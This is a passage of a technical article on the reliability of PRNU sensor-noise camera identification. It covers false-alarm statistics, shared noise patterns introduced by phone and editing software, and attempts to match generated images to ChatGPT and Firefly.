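A few difficult photographs can make the false-alarm rate far higher than predicted. Suppose that $z$ has a standard deviation of 1, as the theory requires, in 99% of comparisons and a standard deviation of 2 in the other 1%. The first group produces practically no PCE values above 60. In the second, a PCE of 60 is only 3.87 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about $5.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Because the second group is 1% of all comparisons, the overall false-alarm rate is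 about $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, more than 100 million times the prediction. Someone who checked only ordinary values of $z$, such as those between −2 and 2, would hardly notice the difference.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Pérez-González and colleagues found that a generalized bell curve, which has an extra parameter for its shape, fits the scores of non-matching pictures slightly better than the standard curve. They estimate its parameters from pictures taken by other cameras. The better fit should improve predictions for scores that occur fairly often. We can be less confident in predictions for scores so rare that none appear in the data, because those still depend on the choice of curve.

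Wrong labels are another reason for the gap. Goljan and colleagues knew which account had posted each photograph, but not which individual camera had taken it. Two members of a family may post pictures from one camera under separate accounts, or someone may sell a camera to another Flickr user. The test then correctly matches photographs from both accounts, but the researchers counted these matches as false alarms. The true false-alarm rate may therefore be below $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

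Shared cameras can't explain the high scores between different models, because two accounts that share a camera also share its model. They could explain some of the roughly 470 same-model false alarms, but so could software that leaves the same pattern in every camera of that model. Wrong labels can also inflate the rate of missed matches. If a user replaced a broken camera with another of the same model, the study could treat both as one camera and count a correct rejection as a miss.

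### What a test with no false alarms can prove

The theoretical rate of $5 \times 10^{-15}$ would be almost impossible to confirm by experiment. A test that produces no false alarms shows that the rate is probably low, but how low depends on the number of trials. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent. The probability of no false alarms in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

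$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if there are no false alarms in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3%. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for more than 30 cases.

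For the 1,024,050 comparisons between different camera models, the rule gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of about $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$, or one in 340,000. Confirming the theoretical rate would require about 600 trillion comparisons without a false alarm. An expert who quotes the theoretical rate in court is therefore quoting a prediction from a mathematical model of noise, which no one has confirmed by testing cameras.

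When a test produces some errors, testers can use a related rule called the rule of 30. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) describe it in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing systems that recognize faces, fingerprints and other human features. If a test produces at least 30 errors, testers can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. For example, if a test produces 30 errors in 3,000 trials, the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. For a margin of 10%, the test must produce at least 260 errors.

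The rule of 30, like the rule of three, assumes independent trials, and the Flickr comparisons were not independent. If they had been, the 470 or so false alarms between cameras of the same model would be more than enough to satisfy the rule, and the measured rate of $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ would probably be within 10% of the true one.

### Why a million comparisons are not a million trials

The Flickr study compared each fingerprint with about 150 photographs from other models and about 150 from the same model. If the cleaning steps failed to remove a regular pattern from one fingerprint, it could falsely match a large share of the photographs from the same model, because many of them may contain the same pattern. If it matched 100, the study would record 100 false alarms, but they would all come from the pattern left in one camera's fingerprint. Similarly, one fingerprint that matches none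 of 150 photographs provides less evidence that false alarms are rare than 150 fingerprints that are each compared with one photograph and don't match it.

A single odd photograph can have the same effect. In the database experiment, each of the 145 photographs appeared in 6,827 comparisons, so the nearly 990,000 results are much better evidence about those photographs than about photographs in general.

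Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000. Non-matching trials are strictly independent only if no person appears in more than one. Each trial needs two people, so $n$ people provide only $n/2$ trials, and the 6,827 Flickr fingerprints would provide 3,413. With no false alarms in 3,413 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$, or one in 1,100. This is 300 times the limit obtained by treating every comparison between different camera models as independent.

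That limit is too pessimistic, because the additional comparisons contain some information. Mansfield and Wayman recommend comparing every sample with every other person's record, since this reduces the uncertainty even though the results are related. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the results are related.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a formula for this. They studied face recognition, but they say their findings apply to any task that asks whether two items share a source. Suppose a tester compares every pair among $G$ cameras and measures a false-alarm rate of $\hat p$. The variance of that measurement is

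$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\,V + \frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\,C$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the result for one pair of cameras, and $C$ is the covariance between the results for two pairs that share a camera. $C$ is zero if a false alarm between cameras A and B doesn't change the probability of one between A and C, and positive if it raises that probability. As cameras are added, the term containing $C$ shrinks more slowly than the term containing $V$, because it falls with the number of cameras rather than the number of pairs, which grows roughly with the square of the number of cameras.

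Even a weak relationship is enough for $C$ to dominate. Comparing every pair among 6,827 cameras would give 23.3 million comparisons. If $C$ is zero, these are equivalent to 23.3 million independent trials. If $C$ is just 1% of $V$, the formula gives the same variance as about 169,000 independent trials, less than 1% of the number of comparisons. The Flickr study made fewer comparisons, so these exact figures don't apply to it, but its results would lose precision for the same reason.

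Fogliato and colleagues also showed how ignoring this dependence can mislead. They simulated two face-matching programs with the same true false-alarm rate of 10%, using 50 people with five pictures each, which gave 30,625 comparisons between different people. The usual calculation treated all of these comparisons as independent and produced confidence intervals so narrow that a tester could have wrongly concluded that one program was worse than the other.

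They recommend an interval that estimates $C$ from the data and uses it to reduce the effective number of trials. The method never reduces that number below $G/2$, however strong the relationship appears. For the Flickr fingerprints, this minimum is 3,413, the same number that Mansfield and Wayman's rule gives. If there are no false alarms, as in the comparisons between different models, $C$ can't be estimated from the results, so the cautious choice is to use the minimum. The actual upper limit for those comparisons is probably well below one in 1,100, but the count alone can't justify one in 340,000.

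Another common method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the original results and measures how much the error rate varies among them. It fails when a test has no false alarms, because every new sample has none either and the interval has no width. Fogliato and colleagues found that even the better versions gave intervals that were too narrow when errors were very rare, which is when camera examiners need them.

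The roughly 470 false alarms between cameras of the same model may be concentrated in a few models, because cameras of one model run much the same software. If so, the number of models in the collection, only 150, may matter more than the number of cameras, and an examiner would need a separate false-alarm rate for each model. A model with 40 cameras in the collection would provide only 20 strictly independent pairs. Even if none of those pairs produced a false alarm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that model's rate at about 15%.

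Collecting more photographs from the same source wouldn't solve every problem. Mansfield and Wayman note that once a test reaches a certain size, the choice of volunteers or test conditions causes more error than the size of the test does. The Flickr study's error rates describe cameras that people were using by 2009. Loison and colleagues found that the threshold of 60 no longer separated matches from non-matches on newer phones.

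Replacing the old error rates with equally precise new ones would take a huge amount of testing. The smallest groups that Loison and colleagues tested each had two phones, which supplied all 40 non-matching comparisons. Even if none of the 40 had produced a false alarm, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 7.5% on the false-alarm rate. To show that one phone model has a false-alarm rate below $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, a tester would need 125,000 independent comparisons without a false alarm. If each phone could be used in only one comparison, that would take 250,000 phones of the same model.

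## When different cameras share a noise pattern

Cameras released since the 2009 Flickr test process pictures far more heavily before saving them. Phones in particular merge exposures, blur backgrounds and smooth away noise. This processing can leave the same pattern, which camera researchers call a non-unique artifact, in pictures from different phones. In some recent camera models the shared pattern is far stronger than the sensor's own, and the false-alarm rates from 2009 no longer hold.

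### Old threshold, new cameras

Iuliani and colleagues went back to Flickr to check the threshold of 60 on recent models. They downloaded more than 33,000 pictures from 45 smartphone models and 25 other camera models, and attributed them to 372 individual phones and 114 cameras. They discarded pictures whose software tag named any of more than 90 editing programs. Because many phones have several lenses, they kept only the pictures taken at each user's most common focal length. They built each fingerprint from 20 to 35 pictures and compared it with pictures by other users of the same model, making about 81,000 comparisons.

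| Camera model | False-alarm rate at a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro Max | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 28.6% |
| Leica Q2 | 38% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% |

In the 2009 test, the average rate for cameras of the same model was about 0.046%. The Galaxy S10's rate is nearly 400 times as high.

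Older phones don't have this problem. Amped Software's *Is PRNU Camera Identification Still Reliable?* (2020) describes a test on 35 portable devices released between about 2010 and 2015, which produced only sporadic false matches, all with scores below 100. The post is by Marco Fontani, who co-wrote the study and works for Amped, which sells image-forensics software to police.

Shared ownership can't explain these false alarms, though it could explain some of those in 2009. The X-T30 writes its serial number into every file, and the five Fujifilm users' serial numbers were different, even though a rate of 99.2% is roughly what we would expect if they had all borrowed the same camera. The iPhone 11 Pro's false matches involved only three of the seven phones, and location tags showed that their owners took pictures in places far apart.

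Some of the rates come from very few devices. The Huawei P20 Pro figure is based on two phones, which is enough to show that false matches happen but not how common they are for that model. The false-alarm rate can also vary with the resolution setting. On Huawei's Mate 20 Pro, it was 27.4% at 20 megapixels, 4.2% at 10 megapixels and zero at the full 40. Iuliani and colleagues considered pixel binning, in which a phone combines neighbouring cells to make a smaller picture, as a possible cause, but the Huawei P30 Lite also does this and had almost no false alarms.

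### Why a higher threshold doesn't help

Iuliani and colleagues found that raising the score required for a match does not restore the old error rate for the affected models. Pictures from the wrong camera often score well above the median for pictures from the right one, so any threshold high enough to exclude those false matches also rejects more than half of the true ones.

A threshold high enough to limit false alarms can miss most true matches. When Loison and colleagues tested iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running iOS 26.1 in 2026, they had to set the threshold at 1,527 to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%, and only 9 of 80 true matches scored that high. For the same phone model, the threshold was 213 on iOS 26.0.1 and 314 on iOS 26.2. Loison and colleagues caution that the scenes people photographed may account for part of the difference. Still, an examiner who set the threshold on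 one version and used it on the next could accept many false matches or miss many true ones.

More data wouldn't fix this, because the scores for non-matching pictures come from two distinct groups. In *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022) proposed that only some of a phone's pictures contain the shared pattern. Two such pictures from different phones should then match falsely, while any pair in which at least one picture lacks the pattern should behave normally. To test this, they compared individual pictures from 67 Flickr users and labelled a picture as containing the pattern if it falsely matched at least one picture from another phone.

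The theory worked very well for Samsung's Galaxy S10e. Of its 350 pictures, 118 were labelled as affected, and when two affected pictures came from different phones, the pair scored above the threshold 99.81% of the time. If the affected pictures were spread evenly among the phones, about 11% of all pairs from different phones would consist of two affected pictures, since $(118/350)^2 \approx 0.11$. The overall false-alarm rate would then be about 11%, but that figure would be misleading for any individual pair, because the rate is nearly 100% when both pictures are affected and close to zero otherwise.

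Nisar Bhat and Bianchi therefore trained a classifier to recognize affected pictures from the statistical relationships between neighbouring pixels. It correctly identified 98.8% of affected pictures and all unaffected ones, but it needs training pictures from the exact camera model. The theory worked poorly for the Huawei Mate 20 Pro. At 10 megapixels, only 10% of pairs labelled as affected scored above the threshold, perhaps because different shooting modes leave different patterns.

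### Apple's artificial blur

Researchers have traced the iPhone false matches to portrait mode, which keeps a person sharp and blurs the background to imitate an expensive lens. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) explains how portrait mode creates them. The phone takes an ordinary picture and estimates how far away each part of the scene is. It then blurs the distant parts, which removes most of their natural noise, including the PRNU. The blurred areas would look unnaturally smooth beside the sharp ones, so the phone adds artificial noise.

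That noise is a fixed pattern, which the phone makes stronger or weaker to suit the picture. In the blurred areas, the finished picture $Z$ is

$$Z = Y' + \gamma\, g(Y')\, P + \Phi$$

where $Y'$ is the blurred picture, $P$ is Apple's pattern and $\Phi$ is all other noise. The factor $\gamma$ depends on the camera's sensitivity setting and $g$ on the brightness of the area. The formula closely resembles the sensor model, so averaging many portraits brings out $P$ in the same way that averaging ordinary pictures brings out the fingerprint $K$.

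The three iPhone 11 Pro users whose phones matched falsely all had portraits among their reference pictures, so their fingerprints contained Apple's pattern. Their portraits matched one another's fingerprints, and the pictures correctly rejected were all ordinary photographs. PCE does little to prevent these false matches, because the pattern doesn't repeat across the frame.

Apple has changed the pattern over time. Portraits from an iPhone 11 Pro running iOS 13.3.1 match those from one running iOS 17.6.1 only if the examiner mirrors one of the patterns. Different models can share a pattern, as the iPhone 13 and iPhone 15 do. An examiner who tests a suspect's iPhone 15 only against other iPhone 15s may overlook an iPhone 13 that would also match.

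Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found Apple's pattern in about 18% of the 12-megapixel images in FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs. The share is probably lower in collections with fewer portraits.

To remove the pattern's influence, they divide each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and measure how well each block's noise correlates with Apple's pattern. They exclude the blocks with high correlation, both when building the fingerprint and when testing the questioned picture. An earlier method by Daniele Baracchi and colleagues used the phone's distance estimates to decide what to exclude, but those estimates don't show exactly where Apple adds noise. In one picture, the earlier method kept an area that consisted almost entirely of Apple's pattern, and the picture scored 1.71 million against another person's iPhone on a scale similar to PCE. For a 12-megapixel picture, that score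 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, far higher than PRNU normally produces. Excluding blocks by their correlation with the pattern reduced the score to 4.62.

For the three iPhone 11 Pro users, the new method left only a few errors at a threshold of 60 and one missed match at 160. It also improved results for an iPhone 12 mini and an iPhone 15 running iOS 17, but some errors remained. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues suspect that newer software adds no noise near edges in the blurred areas. If so, the method would keep those areas even though the blurring has removed most of their PRNU.

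### Samsung's diagonal patterns

Samsung's shared patterns also appear in ordinary photographs. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) built a fingerprint from 20 plain, evenly lit pictures taken with one Galaxy S10 and compared it with pictures from other Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ phones. Samsung sells these models with different chips in the United States than elsewhere. Almost every picture from the non-American phones scored above 60, whichever phone had taken it. The only exceptions were pictures assembled from several exposures.

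Sliding one of these fingerprints across itself produced partial matches at regular diagonal steps of 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other. This suggests that the software processes pictures in blocks, but no one outside Samsung has established why the pattern is there. American phones don't contain the pattern, and Iuliani and colleagues tested only American versions of these models, so it can't explain the Galaxy S10's false-alarm rate of 18.1%, which remains unexplained.

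Samsung's newer Galaxy S phones seem to be largely free of the diagonal pattern, although five pictures from an S21+ falsely matched the S10 fingerprint. Samsung's cheaper phones still have the problem, including the Galaxy A56, which went on sale in 2025. Most pictures from the A53, A54, A55 and A56 scored above 10,000 against fingerprints from the same model, whether or not they came from the same phone.

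For the older S phones, an examiner can avoid the shared pattern by making the fingerprint from raw files, which contain the sensor's readings before most of the processing. Using a raw fingerprint from their S10 and a threshold of 60, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues detected 94% of true matches and found no false ones. This is good evidence that the sensor's own pattern is still present along with the shared one, though the test involved only a handful of phones. This method also requires having the suspect's phone, since people rarely post raw files online. The affected A-series phones can't save raw files.

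### A pattern from Adobe's software

The false matches for the Leica Q2, a compact camera, arose after the pictures had left the camera. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, examined seven sets of Leica pictures and found false matches in five. A closer look at the metadata showed that all five had passed through Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop. Iuliani and colleagues had tried to exclude edited pictures by checking the software tag, but that check missed these sets.

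The noise in the affected pictures repeated every 128 pixels in both directions. Butora and Bas then put a blank picture through Adobe's software and found the same pattern. Adobe employees told them the pattern was for dithering, which means adding slight variations to an image before rounding its brightness values. Professional cameras record brightness in finer steps than an ordinary JPEG can store, so rounding without dithering can turn a smooth sky into visible bands. Adobe has used this pattern since at least 2014, and it was identical for two different Lightroom users.

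PCE is supposed to penalize repeating patterns, but it barely penalizes one that repeats every 128 pixels. Suppose a shared pattern produces a correlation of 0.02 in a one-megapixel picture, where chance correlations are typically about 0.001 in size. If the pattern repeats every 8 pixels, it lines up with itself at one shift in 64. This raises the average squared correlation from $10^{-6}$ to about $7.25 \times 10^{-6}$, so the PCE is only 55. If it repeats every 128 pixels, it lines up at one shift in 16,384. The average hardly changes, and the PCE is about 390.

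Butora and Bas first tried to subtract one standard copy of the pattern from every picture. This failed because rounding changes the pattern slightly according to the brightness of each pixel, and JPEG compression changes it further. Even the computer's processor made a difference of about 10%. So they estimate the pattern separately for each picture, by cutting the noise residual into tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and averaging them. A 47-megapixel Leica picture has about 2,900 tiles, so averaging reduces noise that doesn't repeat to about a fiftieth of its original strength. They then scale the average to match the pattern's strength in each tile and subtract it.

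This removed all the false matches for the Leica, but it doesn't establish why the Fujifilm X-T30's rate was much higher. Examiners can now check for the pattern using a filter added in Amped Software's *Authenticate Update 40960* (2026).

### Subtracting the background score

The Apple and Adobe remedies depend on knowing what the shared pattern looks like. Loison and colleagues propose a correction that works without that knowledge. They score the questioned picture against the suspect's phone and against other phones of the same model and software version. The average for the other phones is the background score, and they subtract it:

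$$\Delta = \mathrm{PCE}_{\text{suspect}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{PCE}_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of other phones. The shared pattern raises all the scores by a similar amount, so most of its effect cancels. Suppose a picture scores 1,900 against the phone that took it and 1,700 against each of three others. All four scores are far above 60. After the correction, the right phone scores 200 and each of the others scores about −67.

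Loison and colleagues borrowed the idea of correcting scores from speaker recognition, where researchers had long adjusted a voice's score by comparing the recording with other speakers. They tested it on 30 phones, using 20 pictures from each phone to build its fingerprint and 20 more to test it. They set the thresholds so that 5% of non-matching comparisons would be wrongly counted as matches.

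| Phone and software | Phones | True matches detected with plain PCE | True matches detected after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, first version | 5 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
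| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, second version | 3 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, third version | 2 | 47.5% | 70.0% |

The corrected test detected 75 of 80 true matches on iOS 26.1, up from 9 of 80. The iPhones' sensor patterns must still be present, because nothing else in the comparison would consistently identify the right phone. The gains for Google and Samsung phones were smaller. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the corrected test still missed four in ten true matches, so a shared pattern that affects every phone equally can't be the only problem there.

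The results also come from very few phones, with no more than six for any software version. The 240 non-matching comparisons for iOS 26.1 came from only four. Loison and colleagues set the thresholds using the same pictures they used to measure detection, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They acknowledge that a false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for forensic work, but they had too little data to measure a much lower one.

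A more basic problem is that the test relies on the right phone being among the candidates. Its high score raises the background when the examiner tests an innocent phone, which lowers the innocent phone's corrected score. Suppose the right phone is missing and an innocent suspect's phone scores 1,770, while three others score 1,700, 1,690 and 1,700. The background is about 1,697, so the corrected score is about 73. That is above the threshold of 59 that Loison and colleagues used for iOS 26.1, so the innocent phone matches. If the examiner adds the right phone, which scores 1,900, the background rises to 1,747.5. The innocent phone's corrected score falls to 22.5, and it no longer matches.

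The test works only when the phone that took the picture is in the group, so anyone using it must assume that no unknown phone took the picture. Loison and colleagues accept that their method isn't ready for real cases. They suggest that using a fixed set of phones known not to be the suspect's might keep the score from depending on which candidates are chosen, but they haven't tested this.

### Choosing which cameras to test against

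Until someone finds a general remedy, examiners have to check for shared patterns in each case. In 2020, Amped Software advised them to run a separate validation with other phones of the same model and, if possible, the same built-in software. The later discoveries give reasons to go further. If the questioned picture is a portrait, the comparison pictures should include portraits from every model that shares the pattern. If it was processed in Lightroom, the comparison pictures should be too. Comparisons with randomly chosen cameras would mostly miss these patterns and make the test look more reliable than it is.

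The same reasoning applies to other kinds of sources. Klier and Baier found that some AI-generated images falsely match phone fingerprints, so an examiner may need to consider an image generator as a possible source. Someone who suspects that one language model was copied from another also needs to compare the suspected copy with unrelated models, because even these can have some very similar internal weights.

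Testing even a few phones can reveal a widespread problem. If a shared pattern would make half of all phones of a model match falsely, there is only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that none of ten randomly chosen phones would do so. But finding no false matches among ten phones rules out only rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

Each validation also becomes outdated. In *Source Camera Identification*, a review of 100 papers, Klier and Baier found that the newest iPhones in the published test collections dated from 2017 and 2018. They recommend treating each combination of phone and software version as a separate target for identification, because updates can change how a phone processes pictures. Apple releases a major version of iOS every year and smaller updates more often. A phone that police seize today may have had several updates since it took the questioned picture, so the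 examiner should choose comparison phones by the software version in the picture's metadata. If the metadata is missing, the examiner first has to work out the version from the picture itself, and Loison and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably anyone can do that.

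## Matching generated images to an image generator

An image generator builds every picture with the same calculations, which leave small errors in the same places. Although the generator has no sensor, an examiner can average the noise residuals of its pictures and search for the resulting fingerprint in a questioned picture, much as with a camera. A match may point to a whole family of generators, or to one generator producing pictures of one size.

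### Where the pattern comes from

Many generators are latent diffusion models, which start with random noise in a small grid of numbers called the latent grid. A network called the denoiser removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's prompt, and a second network called the decoder turns the finished grid into a picture. If the decoder enlarges the grid eight times in each direction, a grid of 128 by 128 cells becomes a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a block of 8 by 8 pixels for each cell.

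This enlargement, called upsampling, leaves a repeating pattern because the decoder applies the same filters to every cell. If the filters make the first pixel of each block 0.3 brightness levels too bright and the fifth 0.2 levels too dark, the same errors recur every eight pixels, whatever the picture shows. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, averaged the residuals of 1,000 pictures from each of three latent diffusion models. The pattern repeated every four pixels for the two models that enlarge the grid fourfold, and every eight pixels for the one that enlarges it eightfold. The two fourfold models were trained on different collections of pictures, but this made only a minor difference to their patterns.

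The spacing of the pattern therefore depends on the network's design rather than its weights. Two companies that independently choose a factor of eight will get the same spacing. An ordinary photograph may have it too, because JPEG compression also works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Corvi and colleagues found the JPEG grid in pictures from diffusion models trained on compressed photographs of bedrooms. *Chroma Clues* (2026), which averages colour patterns over 400 pictures per source, gives JPEG blocks as a likely reason why the patterns of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and of real photographs look alike. An examiner who relied on the spacing alone could mistake a compressed photograph for a generated picture.

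### Early tests on GANs and diffusion models

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues were the first to apply the camera procedure to image generators, in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018). They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make pictures in competition with a second network that classifies pictures as real or fake. They computed each fingerprint as a plain average of 512 residuals, without the brightness weights used for cameras. They started with one GAN that turned pictures of oranges into pictures of apples and another that generated pictures of kitchens. Pictures correlated clearly with the fingerprint of their own GAN and hardly at all with the other, giving areas under the curve of 0.990 and 0.998.

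They then tested 20 sets of GAN pictures and two Nikon cameras. GANs with the same architecture but different training pictures had distinct but weakly correlated fingerprints, which suggests that the fingerprint comes partly from the architecture and partly from the weights. Five of the sets came from Star-GAN, a single network that uses the same weights to make several kinds of changes to a face. The test often confused two of those five, as we would expect if the weights determine the fingerprint. Overall accuracy was 90.3%, and light JPEG compression reduced it only to 90.1%. All the pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing the size.

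Diffusion models gave less consistent results. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) found strong repeating patterns in images from Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE, but much weaker ones in images from DALL-E 2 and ADM.

More recent work gives better evidence that a fingerprint can be specific to one set of weights. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) trained a separate network for each of six closely related versions of StyleGAN2, a face-generating GAN, to predict certain pixels from the rest of the picture. They then attributed each questioned picture to the version whose network predicted those pixels best. This was correct 98.83% of the time, although all six versions had the same architecture.

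### ChatGPT, Firefly and the camera test

In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) ran the standard camera procedure on pictures from two commercial products, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4. They used Binghamton University's code and generated pictures in three sizes with each product. Three pictures were enough for each fingerprint, and earlier trials had shown that the number of pictures made little difference. They also used photographs from 22 phones, which covered 17 models.

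Marra and colleagues had assumed that a generator adds its pattern to a picture regardless of brightness, whereas PRNU is proportional to brightness. Klier and Baier tested this assumption by correlating noise with brightness in generated pictures and phone photographs. The average correlation was about −0.5 for both, so they kept the camera formula. However, the test covered all the noise in a picture, which tended to fall as brightness rose, while a component that behaved like PRNU would grow. The test therefore provides little evidence about the fingerprint itself.

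| Fingerprint | Questioned pictures | Median PCE, full size | Median PCE, cropped to 512 × 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | ChatGPT 5, same size | 549,325 | 85,060 |
| ChatGPT 5 | ChatGPT 5, different size | 33.8 | 22.2 |
| ChatGPT 5 | Firefly Image 4 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| ChatGPT 5 | Phone photographs | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| Firefly Image 4 | Firefly Image 4, same size | 60,605 | 3,414 |
| Firefly Image 4 | Firefly Image 4, different size | 31.7 | 22.5 |
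| Firefly Image 4 | ChatGPT 5 | 52.2 | 22.0 |
| Firefly Image 4 | Phone photographs | 34.0 | 22.2 |

When the image and fingerprint were the same size, correct matches scored thousands of times higher than the usual camera threshold of 60. When the sizes differed, the typical score was no higher than for an image from another source. A few ChatGPT images must have scored much higher, because the standard deviation in that group was 299. Klier and Baier point out that photographers usually change a picture's shape by cropping it, whereas a generator changes the dimensions of the latent grid. An examiner therefore needs a separate fingerprint for every size a generator offers.

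The upsampling grid can't explain such high scores, because frequent repetition lowers a pattern's PCE. Even a very strong pattern that repeats every eight pixels can't score above about 8 × 8, or 64. By the same reasoning, a score of 85,060 requires a pattern that doesn't repeat within about 290 pixels in either direction. Something else must recur at fixed positions in ChatGPT's pictures of a given size, and Klier and Baier did not identify it. The network may treat parts of the frame differently, or OpenAI may add the same invisible watermark to every picture. Either would produce a high score, but a watermark would not be evidence about the traces that generators leave unintentionally.

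### False matches with phones

Klier and Baier also compared the generated pictures with the phones' fingerprints. At the threshold of 60, every ChatGPT picture matched every phone, and the false-alarm rate for Firefly was 61%. Someone could generate an illegal picture and accuse a phone's owner of taking it, and an examiner who followed the standard procedure might confirm the accusation.

The phones known for false matches, including several Huawei models and iPhones, did no worse than the others. The highest scores came from a Xiaomi Mi Note 10. The phone software that makes different phones match one another is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

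Klier and Baier attribute the false alarms to an anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures. When a generated picture correctly matched its generator's fingerprint, the correlation peak was always in the corner of the correlation map, at the last position. When they cropped all the pictures and fingerprints to the central 512 by 512 pixels, the false-alarm rate fell to zero for both generators and all 22 phones.

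The crop clearly worked, but that doesn't prove the corner caused the false matches. Many programs calculate the correlation at every shift by flipping one pattern and using Fourier transforms, which puts the zero-shift result at the last position in the map. A peak there would mean only that the picture and the fingerprint lined up without being moved, as correct matches of the same size should. Cropping also removed the other edges and the blank padding that the software adds when a picture and a fingerprint differ in size, and any of these could have caused the false matches.

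A calculation that Klier and Baier did not make suggests that the cropped comparisons contain nothing but chance. For unrelated patterns, the earlier bell-curve theory makes PCE the largest of 512 × 512 = 262,144 squared chance values, one for each shift. Treating the shifts as independent, the median $m$ of that largest value satisfies

$$\left[1 - 2Q(\sqrt{m})\right]^{262{,}144} = 0.5$$

where $Q$ is again the probability of exceeding a given value on the bell curve. The solution is about 22, and the medians for unrelated cropped pairs were between 21.6 and 22.5. A score of 22 would be remarkable at a single known alignment but is ordinary for the best of 262,144. The close agreement also implies that the software tried every shift. A simple offset therefore can't explain why pictures of different sizes failed to match.

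Examiners can't crop every picture, because cropping also weakens genuine camera matches. A central square of 512 by 512 pixels contains about one forty-sixth of the pixels in a 12-megapixel photograph. If the sensor's fingerprint is equally strong everywhere, a true match with a PCE of 2,000 would drop to about 44, below the threshold of 60. Klier and Baier found that correct matches survive cropping, but their finding applies to generators, whose patterns are much stronger than a sensor's. For a suspected phone photograph, it would make more sense to crop only as a second test, after a full-size match, and to treat a low cropped score as inconclusive.

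The study was also small. Klier and Baier list 51 test pictures from ChatGPT and 99 from Firefly. Even if all 150 are independent, finding no false matches after cropping only puts an upper limit of about 2% on the false-alarm rate, by the rule of three. Klier and Baier acknowledge that the pictures lacked variety and the phones were outdated.

The image sizes listed for the two generators may also be swapped. The published list gives ChatGPT the larger images, such as 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, but a caption describes a Firefly match at that size. The PCE scores also suggest a swap. PCE for a true match should fall roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, and cropping reduced it by a factor of 18 for Firefly but only 6.5 for ChatGPT. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 16 times as many pixels as the crop, which is close to the reduction for Firefly, and one of 1,536 by 1,024 has six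 times as many, which is close to the reduction for ChatGPT. If the sizes were swapped, the results suggest that both generators' patterns extend over the whole frame.

### After editing and sharing

Klier and Baier altered their pictures only by cropping them, but pictures found online have usually been altered more. The University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection methods vulnerable to attack*, a summary of tests on 14 fingerprinting methods, reports that compression, resizing or blurring was sometimes enough to damage the fingerprint. The effect of sharing a picture online can depend on its size as well as the website. *TrueFake* (2025), which collected real and generated pictures shared on three social networks, found that X left pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged.

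*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses for seven generators with public weights. Its method, SpCon, uses the candidate generator's variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs the decoder with an encoder that turns pictures into latent grids. SpCon passes the questioned picture through the VAE twice and measures how much it changes each time, separately for coarse and fine detail. Pictures made with that decoder tend to change in a characteristic way.

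They set one threshold for each generator, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate, and used it in every later test. These tests included images altered by one of 34 edits, such as compression, rotation or added noise, and images shared on Telegram, WeChat and Facebook.

| Method and reference pictures | Detected, unaltered | Detected after one edit | Detected after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpCon, with pictures from all competing sources | 99.8% | 69.0% | 66.1% |
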